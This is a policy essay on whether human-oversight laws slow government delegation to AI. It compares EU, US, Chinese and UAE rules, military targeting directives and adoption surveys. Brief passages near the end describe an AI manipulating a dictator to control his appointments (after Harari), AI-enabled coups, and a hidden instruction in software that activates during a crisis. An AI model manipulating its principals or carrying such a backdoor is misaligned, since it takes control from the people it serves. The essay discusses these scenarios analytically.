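Oversight laws generally assume that a human can improve on the machine. But as Green pointed out, agencies adopt these systems because they predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to check the systems' quality.

Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of a system's wrong decisions and mistakenly change 2 per cent of its right ones. If they review all of its 100,000 decisions, the effect depends on how accurate the system is.

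| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 5,800 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 600 | 1,980 | 2,380 |

The same reviewers nearly halve the worse system's errors but more than double the better system's. With these invented rates, review reduces errors only when the system's own error rate is above about 3.2 per cent.

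Real studies show a similar pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding a person reduced performance where the AI outperformed people, but where it did not, the combination did better than either alone. A better model can therefore make human review less useful, or even harmful.

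Reviewers are likely to notice that the system is usually right and to change fewer of its decisions. This is reasonable and limits the harm from mistaken changes, but it makes their review nominal. Rare errors are also harder to find, because people tend to miss things that seldom appear, even when searching for them.

Average accuracy leaves out much that an agency should consider before dropping its reviewers. A system that is right in 99 per cent of cases might be wrong about most claimants with irregular earnings, and a reviewer who knows this can concentrate on them. A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks, for example from telephoning the claimant. Where the law gives officials a real choice, there may be no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. The agency could also let reviewers turn refusals into awards but not the reverse, so that any mistakes they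 added would cost the state money but would not deprive a claimant of rent money.

Human reviewers may lose the skill to check AI recommendations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* argues that as automated checking improves, human skill at checking becomes less valuable, so people and employers have less reason to maintain it. An official who has only ever approved recommendations would struggle to decide a disputed claim, or to take over if the agency had to switch the system off.

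The office could preserve that skill by sending a random 5 per cent of claims to officials who decide them unaided. Their decisions would also provide an independent check on the system. This would take 2,500 hours a year, three times as long as reviewing the same number of claims for ten minutes each. It would also limit the gain in output per official to 20 times.

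## Decisions that the mandates do not cover

Most oversight mandates protect identified individuals. Someone who applies for a benefit, a loan or a visa can ask how the authority reached its decision. But governments also decide where to send troops, which regulations to repeal and how much to spend on housing, and those decisions have no applicant who could ask for an explanation.

If an agency uses software to refuse a family's housing benefit claim, Article 22 of the GDPR usually requires a law that permits automated refusals. Now suppose a ministry's AI model recommends lowering the income limit from €2,000 to €1,900 a month, the minister agrees, and 8,000 families lose the benefit. Article 22 does not apply to the recommendation, because it is not a decision about a particular family. The article does apply when the agency enforces the new limit against each family, but the limit already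 determines the outcome by then.

| Use of AI | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a housing benefit claim | Usually needs a law if no human is meaningfully involved | Apply from December 2027 | Full safeguards |
| Choosing a military target | Outside the GDPR | Outside the Act | Outside the memorandum |
| Drafting or repealing a regulation | Not a decision about a person | Not on the list of high-risk uses | Probably not high-impact if officials decide |
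| Summarising public comments for a minister | Not a decision about a person | Not on the list of high-risk uses | Probably not high-impact |

### Defence and national security

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. If an army lent its face-matching software to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act would apply to that use because it would not be exclusively military. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a parliament that wants human oversight of its army's AI has to legislate for it.

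The GDPR likewise does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. The EU's Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly. In January 2024 it held that the GDPR applied to an Austrian parliamentary committee investigating political influence on a domestic intelligence agency, because the committee was not itself protecting national security. A separate data protection directive covers ordinary policing and contains a similar restriction on solely automated decisions.

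The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

In the United States, M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, which under federal law include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of military forces. A 2024 Biden administration memorandum set separate rules for them, and its accompanying framework banned some uses, such as letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. In June 2026, President Trump replaced both with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".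 It keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It also orders a new governance policy, which should follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", and a classified annex, so the public will not be able to read all the rules.

### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

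The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that its standard for human judgment was deliberately vague because the right amount depends on the circumstances.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, generally do not need the senior review. But an operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm that arrives 20 minutes later, when the formation has scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then find and attack the tanks one by one. If it may, the operator has chosen little more than an area and a type of vehicle.

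This review does seem to slow the military down. Wood and Hamilton (2026) write in *Winning by the Rules* that the 3000.09 review faces the most time pressure, because testing an updated model can take longer than developing the next one. They also point out that cutting the rules would not remove the need to test. A commander has good reason to delay deploying a drone that might attack his own troops, whether or not a directive requires it.

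NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and required annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego asked in June how the update would prevent friendly fire, and he questioned whether the deadline left enough time to analyse the risks (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

Unlike a right that courts enforce, the directive is an executive policy that could be rewritten in 90 days. OQ, the loan applicant in *SCHUFA*, could take her complaint to a judge, and neither the credit agency nor the German government could change Article 22 to defeat her. The Pentagon can discipline staff who ignore Directive 3000.09, but an outsider would have little prospect of enforcing it in court. NSPM-11 states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. The Pentagon has also been "largely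 unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Other democracies also rely on policy. Britain's defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight" in an internal publication, as the Australian military site The Cove notes. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reported in November that governments were about to decide whether to negotiate one. Such weapons had already killed people about two years earlier, when a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut after AI identified the targets.

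### Writing and repealing rules

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool for reviewing regulations. An internal presentation proposed using it to review about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. One official working full time would have had less than four and a half minutes per section, though several may have shared the work. A housing department employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law in places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

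ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation also planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new regulations. A presentation to staff suggested the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department aimed to have a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. Its general counsel told staff, "We want good enough," and said the rules did not have to be perfect or even very good.

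No human-oversight law required an official to write these rules or to choose which to repeal. M-25-21 covers the tools in principle, but an agency can argue that they are not high-impact because officials make the final decision. The main legal constraint is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. To issue or repeal a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons, and a court can set the decision aside if the reasons are arbitrary. The act controls the quality of the reasoning but does not require a person to do it, so it would treat a rule that Gemini drafted the same as one that a lawyer drafted.

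The government can also shorten this process. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to skip public comment when repealing regulations they considered clearly unlawful, under the act's "good cause" exception. If AI selects the rules to repeal and the agency skips public comment, the officials who approve the selection may be the only people who check it before the repeal.

European law would not fill this gap. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not AI that helps ministries write it. The Council of Europe convention comes closer. It requires governments to take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, but lets them choose the measures.

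Advice to ministers is even harder to regulate. Sweden's prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI services such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had elected ChatGPT. No Swedish mandate applied, and it is hard to see how one could, since the prime minister himself would satisfy a law that required a human to make the decision.

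### What the responsible human never sees

A person who approves a decision can judge only the options that reach them. Suppose an AI system sifts 10,000 possible targets and shows a commander 50, and he rejects ten. The system alone rejected the other 9,950. If it systematically overlooked one kind of target, he would have no way to notice, even though overruling the system in a fifth of the cases he saw looks like serious oversight.

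Directive 3000.09 regulates weapons, so it largely leaves out the steps that come before anyone aims one. The war in Iran showed that AI already automates or advises on those steps, according to Just Security. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control, because AI that identifies and recommends targets also reduces the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

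The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking all the steps of an attack should itself count as a weapon system.

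Civilian policy has the same problem with less at stake. In 2025 the British government's Consult tool sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes for officials. Scottish officials checked the themes and, because this was the tool's first live use, also read every response. The time savings depend on officials eventually reading only some of them. A minister would then rely on the tool to flag a danger that only one person, perhaps a nurse, had described.

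The AI Act has a test for preparatory systems, but the test matters only for uses already on the high-risk list. The *SCHUFA* test is more promising because it depends on how strongly a score influences the outcome, regardless of who formally decides. But it applies only when the decision affects a specific person, which is not the case for a summary of 2,000 comments.

### Slow welfare offices and fast ministries

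These gaps weaken the first premise of the reversal claim, that the mandates apply to the decisions governments want to automate. A democracy could insist on human review of every sickness claim while AI drafted its regulations and selected its military targets. Repealing one rule can change more lives than a year of sickness claims, but a ministry may repeal only a few hundred rules a year, while welfare and tax offices make millions of decisions. A simple count of decisions would therefore make such a country look slow to delegate.

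The gaps matter even more for the worry about disempowerment. A government depends somewhat on benefit officers, but far more on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and on senior officials, who can refuse to draft an unlawful order. These people could stop a seizure of power, but the mandates do little to preserve the government's dependence on them.

Defenders of democratic institutions can reply that the laws leave these areas out because other checks already exist there. Legislatures vote on budgets and can investigate ministers, courts can strike down regulations, and the military chain of command makes named officers responsible for the use of force. A right to human review suits a benefit claimant who has no other power over the agency, but Congress can already stop a weapon by refusing to fund it.

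Congress has been using some of this power. Section 1061 of its defence act for 2026 gave it more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would go further and write the 3000.09 review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also bar AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish these requirements by itself. In late October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards.

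However, in the same draft the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently wants to control delegation more than to slow it. The Arms Control Association also notes that the draft relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two thirds. One expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that without ways to hold people accountable, the law might preserve only the appearance of human control.

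The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will test how much Congress can delay. The command is meant to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots, and it needs authorisation by statute. But if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to an internal memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project's leaders aim to have the command operating by October 2027.

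Even if these other checks work well, they give the reversal claim only limited support. A Congress that refused to fund autonomous weapons would make the United States slower to delegate, but a budget vote is not a human-oversight mandate. Authoritarian rulers also have generals and budgets, and they have their own reasons to want a person in charge of the weapons, as China's 2026 statements with the United States on human control suggest. They mostly lack independent legislatures and courts, but those are the checks that democracies use least in defence.

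## Limits that authoritarian states place on automated decisions

China's written laws limit automated decisions in much the same ways as those of European democracies. People can refuse a solely automated decision, agencies must review camera evidence before they punish anyone, and AI may not decide court cases. Premise 3 of the reversal claim, that autocracies lack equal limits, is therefore doubtful if it refers only to written law. It could still be true in practice, because a limit restrains a government only if someone can enforce it or the ruler has his own reasons to respect it.

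### The right to refuse in China

Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) lets people demand an explanation of decisions that may significantly affect their rights and interests, and refuse to let an organisation make those decisions by automated means alone. The law expressly applies to state bodies as well as companies.

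A Chinese agency can automate decisions first and leave it to people to refuse them, unlike a European agency bound by Article 22 of the GDPR. Britain now allows much the same for decisions that use no sensitive data.

The Chinese law also defines automated decision-making more narrowly, as using a program to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour, health or finances and then make a decision. Software that calculates child benefit from a birth date and an address might not count. However, Article 24 has no exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 44 instead lets other laws and administrative regulations restrict the right to refuse data processing. China's cabinet, the State Council, issues administrative regulations, so the executive can probably create its own exceptions.

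People can sue an organisation that rejects their request. If a violation affects many people, prosecutors, consumer groups specified by law and organisations chosen by the internet regulator can also sue. The independent groups that defeated SyRI in the Netherlands would have needed such official approval. A company that seriously breaks the law risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its turnover. When a state body breaks the law, a higher body or the regulator must instead order a correction and discipline the officials responsible.

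There appears to be no published case of a citizen using Article 24 against a state body. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since Chinese courts do not publish all their judgments and an agency may give in before a case reaches court. But China has had no equivalent of *SCHUFA*, in which a court explained what the right requires and so warned every other organisation.

### Traffic cameras and the people who check the pictures

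Chinese citizens have had more success against traffic cameras. Article 41 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) prohibits agencies from using an electronic monitoring record as evidence for a penalty unless they have reviewed it. Agencies must also publish the locations of their cameras, promptly notify the person facing the penalty and let them respond.

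Yu Lingyun's *交警非现场执法的规范构建* (2021) describes how traffic fines based on camera evidence work. A camera photographs the car, and someone checks the picture before entering the offence into the system. The driver can then accept the penalty and pay in an app. For fines of up to 200 yuan, or about US$28, the platform generates the official decision, usually without an officer's signature. A driver who disputes the offence can stop the process and have an officer take over. Larger fines and licence suspensions always go to officers.

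A person therefore checks the evidence, while the platform sets the fine. The police have so many pictures to examine that they have used auxiliary staff, and Yu expects human review to become unnecessary once the technology makes almost no errors. Article 41 would not clearly prevent the police from ending human review, because it requires the agency to review the record but does not say that a person must do so. The requirement for manual review comes from separate traffic regulations, which are easier to change than a statute.

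Drivers do take the police to court. The cases that Yu discusses predate Article 41, but the judges applied very similar rules. They usually annulled a fine when the pictures did not clearly show the offence. Some drivers also objected that no officer had signed the decision. At least one appeal body agreed, annulled the fine and ordered the police to decide again. Other judges considered the missing signature a minor defect or accepted an electronic seal.

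But drivers' excuses very rarely succeeded, and the courts sometimes lowered the standard to suit automated enforcement. Under Chinese traffic law, a driver who is with his car and leaves after an oral warning should not receive a parking fine. Courts have accepted a roadside sign as the warning, although a sign does not show whether the driver is willing to leave. They have also generally refused to hear drivers who sued over an offence recorded on the platform before accepting a penalty, because no official decision yet existed. Joseph Pintarich lost his Australian tax case on similar grounds.

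A more recent dispute shows how little a review may involve. In September 2024 a camera in Henan province photographed a driver named Liu holding a phone, and the police fined him 200 yuan. Liu appealed to the Shanzhou district government, which upheld the fine within three weeks. Its decision, *行政复议决定书* (2024), relies on the clarity of the pictures and the camera's test certificate. It does not cite Article 41 or discuss who checked the pictures before the police used them.

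These cases show that Chinese law can bind the state when little is at stake, but they do not show that it slows delegation. Agencies responsible for shipping, markets and the environment have copied the traffic police's methods, and the rules on camera evidence developed as the practice spread. Losing a case about a parking fine also does little harm to an authoritarian government, which may even welcome a ruling that disciplines careless local police.

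### Judges and large models

China's Supreme People's Court does not allow AI to decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Under its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AI output is only for reference, the judge remains responsible, and anyone using a court's AI system may stop at any time.

But the opinion also directs courts to build a working system of AI support by 2025 and to reduce judges' administrative workload significantly by 2030. It encourages the use of software that drafts legal documents, so a judge could comply by signing a judgment that a machine wrote. The opinion is judicial policy rather than a statute, and it creates no separate remedy for litigants. A losing party could appeal but would struggle to prove that the judge had merely approved a draft.

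Guidance for the rest of the government is weaker still. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the country's economic planning agency issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). According to China Daily (2025), the guidelines emphasise that AI should play an auxiliary role, partly because models can present false information as fact. But they offer departments only a "basic reference", in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so a claimant would struggle to sue an agency for ignoring them.

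The guidelines also encourage officials to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting. They urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as their superiors and tell staff not to enter state secrets into unclassified models. Such rules mainly protect central control and secrecy. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* call for faster AI adoption in almost every part of Chinese society until 2035. An official unsure whether the limits or adoption matter more has good reason to choose adoption.

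| Chinese rule | Main limit | Who can enforce it against a state body | Use by citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | People can refuse a solely automated decision | The person affected, prosecutors, approved organisations, higher state bodies | No known case against a state body |
| Administrative Penalty Law, Article 41 | An agency must review monitoring records before using them as evidence | The person punished, through an appeal or a court | Drivers won some cases under similar earlier rules |
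| Supreme People's Court opinion | AI may not replace the judge | Mainly higher courts | No separate remedy |
| Guidelines on large models | AI should have an auxiliary role | Higher state bodies | No remedy |

### The United Arab Emirates advertises speed

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), also a closed autocracy, presents fast delegation as an achievement. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, announced that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about US$3.5 billion) to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. It planned, among other things, to introduce more than 200 AI tools and automate all government processes. In April 2025 the federal cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to connect laws with court rulings and public services and to suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In June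 2025 the federal government announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

It is harder to establish what the UAE has delivered. In October 2025 Abu Dhabi added a feature to TAMM, its government services app, that can renew licences and pay bills automatically. This is useful, but Nordic agencies have automated routine decisions with ordinary software for decades. Drafting laws faster does not delegate decisions to AI if ministers still decide what the laws should contain. No independent body appears to have checked the 70 per cent figure.

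The UAE's legal obstacles to automating government decisions are low. Its 2021 data protection law lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it exempts government data and the public authorities that process personal data. Chinese citizens, by contrast, can invoke Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law against a government agency. The UAE is probably faster than Germany or Finland if speed is measured by the wait for legal permission, but that does not establish that it has delegated a larger share of its decisions to AI.

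### Why a ruler might hesitate

A ruler may avoid using an AI system that he cannot check, even if no court can restrain him. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictatorships are more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI system that learned to manipulate an American president would still have to overcome Congress, the courts, the states and the press. In a dictatorship, it might only have to manipulate the dictator, who already distrusts everyone around him.

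Harari compares a dictator who relies on AI to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. In Harari's modern version, an AI security system warns a dictator that his defence minister is planning a coup. The dictator may be killed if he ignores the warning, but if he always obeys such warnings, the system's output determines who serves in his government.

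Harari's argument gives dictators a good reason to be careful about delegating, but it doesn't show that they are, and Tiberius did delegate. It also gives a ruler little reason to keep clerks deciding benefits claims, because the danger comes from a few decisions about security, appointments and information.

Chinese policy suggests some fear of algorithms that others control. Since March 2022, major online platforms whose recommendation systems can influence public opinion have had to file details with the government (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026). Rules on generative AI also require human review of politically sensitive functions. But these duties apply to companies, and they strengthen the state's control over AI without limiting the state's own use of it.

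Anastasopoulos and Lian's main argument is about AI that tries to identify opponents before they act. Such a system needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. Lowering the threshold helps the state catch more real opponents, but it also leads the state to harass more innocent people, who may become angry enough to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

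Because active opponents are rare, even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than opponents. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an active opponent and the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of opponents and 99 per cent of innocent people. In a city of a million, it flags 99 of the 100 opponents along with 9,999 innocent people. If officers spend half an hour checking each flag, the checks take about 5,000 hours and slow the system down. If they skip the checks, the police pursue about 100 innocent people for every real opponent.

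Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that better AI cannot remove this dilemma seems too strong. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people and 100 real threats, and officers could check them all in about 100 hours. They argue more convincingly that such accuracy may be unattainable. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and officials falsify the data to please their superiors.

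The dilemma restrains only a ruler who fears the anger of the people he wrongly punishes. China's government abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls soon after protests spread across the country in late 2022, although it also detained some of the protesters. A small, closely guarded minority has much less power to put such pressure on a ruler. He may therefore be cautious about errors that affect the majority but tolerate enormous errors that affect such a minority.

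Rulers have also promised to keep people in charge of military AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

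Such a promise could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that one switches the system on. Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 was narrower but clearer, since it specified that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 statements suggest that both leaders want the public to believe people will stay in control, but not that any enforceable limit exists.

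### Why a ruler might prefer machines

Dictators also have reason to fear the people they rely on, because generals stage coups, officials take bribes and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed many people to cooperate in seizing or keeping power, and that AI could remove this need. An army of machines loyal to one man would not refuse his orders on grounds of conscience.

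Chinese institutions already use automation to monitor their own staff. The Supreme People's Court forbids AI to replace judges, but it encourages software that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual standard and that checks for signs of corruption. A judge who knows that an unusual ruling will trigger a warning may keep to the typical outcome, so the software can influence cases that it does not formally decide. Yu notes that officers cannot easily delete a traffic-camera offence as a favour once it is in the system.

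Rulers who automate decisions still depend on their subordinates. During a 2022 banking scandal in Henan, officials turned depositors' COVID-19 health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. This restricted the movement of more than 1,300 people who posed no health risk. The authorities later punished five officials. A central government could conclude that it should take control of such systems away from local officials, or that the systems let a few officials do too much damage too quickly.

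The central question is whether a ruler can verify that software will obey him better than he can verify that a general will. He can test software thousands of times and record everything it does, which he cannot do with a general. But a programmer could hide an instruction that takes effect only during a crisis. A ruler who cannot read the code must trust the engineers who can, so he may end up depending on them instead of on generals.

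These motives probably lead authoritarian states to delegate decisions to AI at different speeds at different levels of government. A cautious ruler would keep personal control of military command, senior appointments and succession, while using AI to control judges, police and clerks.

### Six systems under different regimes

Democracies also have safeguards that exist only on paper. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems used for surveillance, policing, fraud detection or war. They used public records, investigations, audits and press reports to trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They then looked for features that support authoritarian practices, such as weak accountability or punishing people before they have done anything.

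| System and country | Purpose | What the study found about checks | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Tracking cars by their licence plates | Police must record why they search the data, but often give vague reasons | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary | Expanding |
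| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | The city tested it for bias and disclosed the results | Dismantled |
| Lavender, Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly took 20 seconds to check a target | Reportedly out of use, but unconfirmed |
| IJOP, China | Policing in Xinjiang | Little information on oversight | Expanding |
| Sfera, Russia | Face recognition on the Moscow metro | Limits in a biometric data law exempt law enforcement | Expanding |

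Sania and colleagues expected the harmful features to differ greatly between regimes, but found no clear pattern. They recorded "symbolic safeguards", meaning checks without real enforcement, only for the American and Israeli systems. In the Israeli case, analysts reviewed decisions about whether to kill someone. The military said that they verified whether each target met the legal criteria, but according to the investigation that the study cites, they used their 20 seconds per target mainly to confirm that the target was male.

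The researchers found less information about oversight in the Chinese and Russian systems and in Lavender than in the others, so their findings do not show that the Chinese and Russian systems had better safeguards. Researchers can recognise a safeguard as symbolic only if a government claims to have it and someone can find out how it works. Reports indicate that in Xinjiang fairly simple rules determined whom the authorities detained, although advanced cameras supplied the data. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, and by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

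The study has other limits. Sania and colleagues chose systems that could serve authoritarian purposes and searched mostly for features that made them dangerous, leaving possible mitigating features for later research. They relied on English-language sources, and the six systems differ too much from one another to represent their countries. The study also did not measure how many decisions each government delegated or how quickly, so it cannot test the reversal claim directly.

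Its most useful case for that claim is SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. Tests had shown that it wrongly flagged non-citizens more often than Dutch citizens and performed worse than the existing process. Amsterdam delegated less because it tested the system, disclosed the results and acted on them. A rule that only required an official to approve each flag could have left SlimmeCheck in use.

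## What comparisons of democracies and autocracies show

No international source counts the decisions that governments leave to machines. The published comparisons cover strategies, pilot projects, surveillance cameras and officials who use chatbots, all of which can increase while people still decide every case. This limited evidence gives the reversal claim little support. Rich autocracies and rich democracies have similar average scores for government use of AI, and scores vary much more within each group than between them.

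### Plans, pilots and single systems

Some adoption figures measure little more than intentions. *UK leads in European government AI adoption* (Horton, 2025) cites a Capgemini survey in which 90 per cent of public sector organisations planned to explore, pilot or implement agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) within two or three years. An agency could be included in that figure if it planned only to explore the technology. The OECD (2025), an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, found that many government AI initiatives that did start had remained pilots.

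The OECD also collected 200 government uses of AI in 11 areas, including tax, policing and the courts. According to its *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, staff found them through desk research, meetings with officials and existing databases, so the collection gives examples of what governments do but does not show how common each use is. Officials told the OECD that older systems can become so ordinary that nobody reports them as AI any more, so the collection may miss some of the most automated offices. This may be a particular problem in tax administration. In March 2025, larger databases listed nearly 1,500 uses in the EU and about 700 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Like the American inventories, they count systems, so they do not show how many cases each system decides.

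The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which draws on a separate survey of governments, reports that 35 of the 36 member countries with data used AI. From 2023 to 2025, the share using it in internal processes rose from 70 to 86 per cent, and the share using it in public services rose from 67 to 75 per cent. The share using it in policymaking hardly changed, going from 33 to 36 per cent. A government counts as a user even if it has only one AI system, and there are no figures for Germany or the United States.

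The OECD's own examples show that governments can use AI without delegating decisions on individual cases to it. Iceland has a chatbot that answers citizens' questions, and South Korea has a tool that drafts procurement documents. Brazil's Alice system checked nearly 191,000 public purchases for signs of fraud or error in 2023 and triggered 203 audits.

Almost all OECD members are democracies, so the OECD survey can't be used to compare regimes, but it offers slight evidence about oversight laws. Seven of the 36 countries surveyed used AI in all four activities measured: internal processes, public services, policymaking and oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in 23 of the 36 countries and in five of those seven (Estonia, France, Latvia, Luxembourg and Norway). If the article made no difference, it would apply in about four or five of the seven. The survey therefore gives no sign that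 Article 22 keeps governments from using AI widely, though it could still keep them from letting AI decide alone.

### A survey with three autocracies at the top

The figures most favourable to the reversal claim come from Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,335 public employees in ten countries. Public First, a research firm, combined their answers about enthusiasm, training, tools, permission and integration into daily work into a score out of 100. Saudi Arabia scored 66, and Singapore and India scored 58 each. V-Dem classifies all three as autocracies. The seven democracies scored between 42 (France) and 55 (South Africa).

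The score measures what public employees think of AI and what help they get in using it, so it doesn't show how much governments delegate to AI. A Saudi official who enjoys using AI to write emails raises the country's score, but an automated tax system that settles a million returns overnight doesn't, because the survey only covers employees' answers. Public First recruited about 300 people per country through online panels. Public employees in an autocracy may be reluctant to criticise a programme that their rulers promote. Google, which sells AI tools to governments, sponsored the work.

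The scores also do not correspond to countries' oversight laws. South Africa's data protection act has a rule much like Article 22, yet its public employees scored higher than those in the United States and Japan, which have no general national right of that kind.

Heavy use of chatbots isn't confined to autocracies either. About two thirds of the Saudi employees in the survey said they used AI every day, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026). In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey described in George and Klaus's *AI and Democracy* (2026), 64 per cent of American federal employees used an AI application daily or several times a week. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show which workforce uses AI more.

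A second survey, covering 14 countries, also placed the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore among the strongest. Africanews (2026) reported the survey's criticism that many public bodies had automated old systems when they could have redesigned their services. That criticism may be a poor guide to delegation, because an agency that automates an old benefit system could hand over far more decisions than one that launches an attractive new app.

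### The surveillance index of 2019

Before these surveys existed, the best-known evidence on regime type was about police technology. For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries. He looked for facial recognition, software that helps direct police work, and "safe city" platforms, which connect sensors and cameras across a city. At least 75 countries had one or more of these.

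| Regime type | Share with AI surveillance, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 51% |
| Electoral democracies | 41% |
| Electoral autocracies | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 37% |

Feldstein concluded that regime type was a poor predictor of which countries would adopt AI surveillance technology. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had it.

The index recorded only whether a country had the technology, so one town with a safe city platform counted as much as a nationwide network. A country could also count even if its police still made every decision themselves. Some projects barely existed. A Thai technology expert told Feldstein that the "smart city" in Phuket had turned out to be free internet access for tourists.

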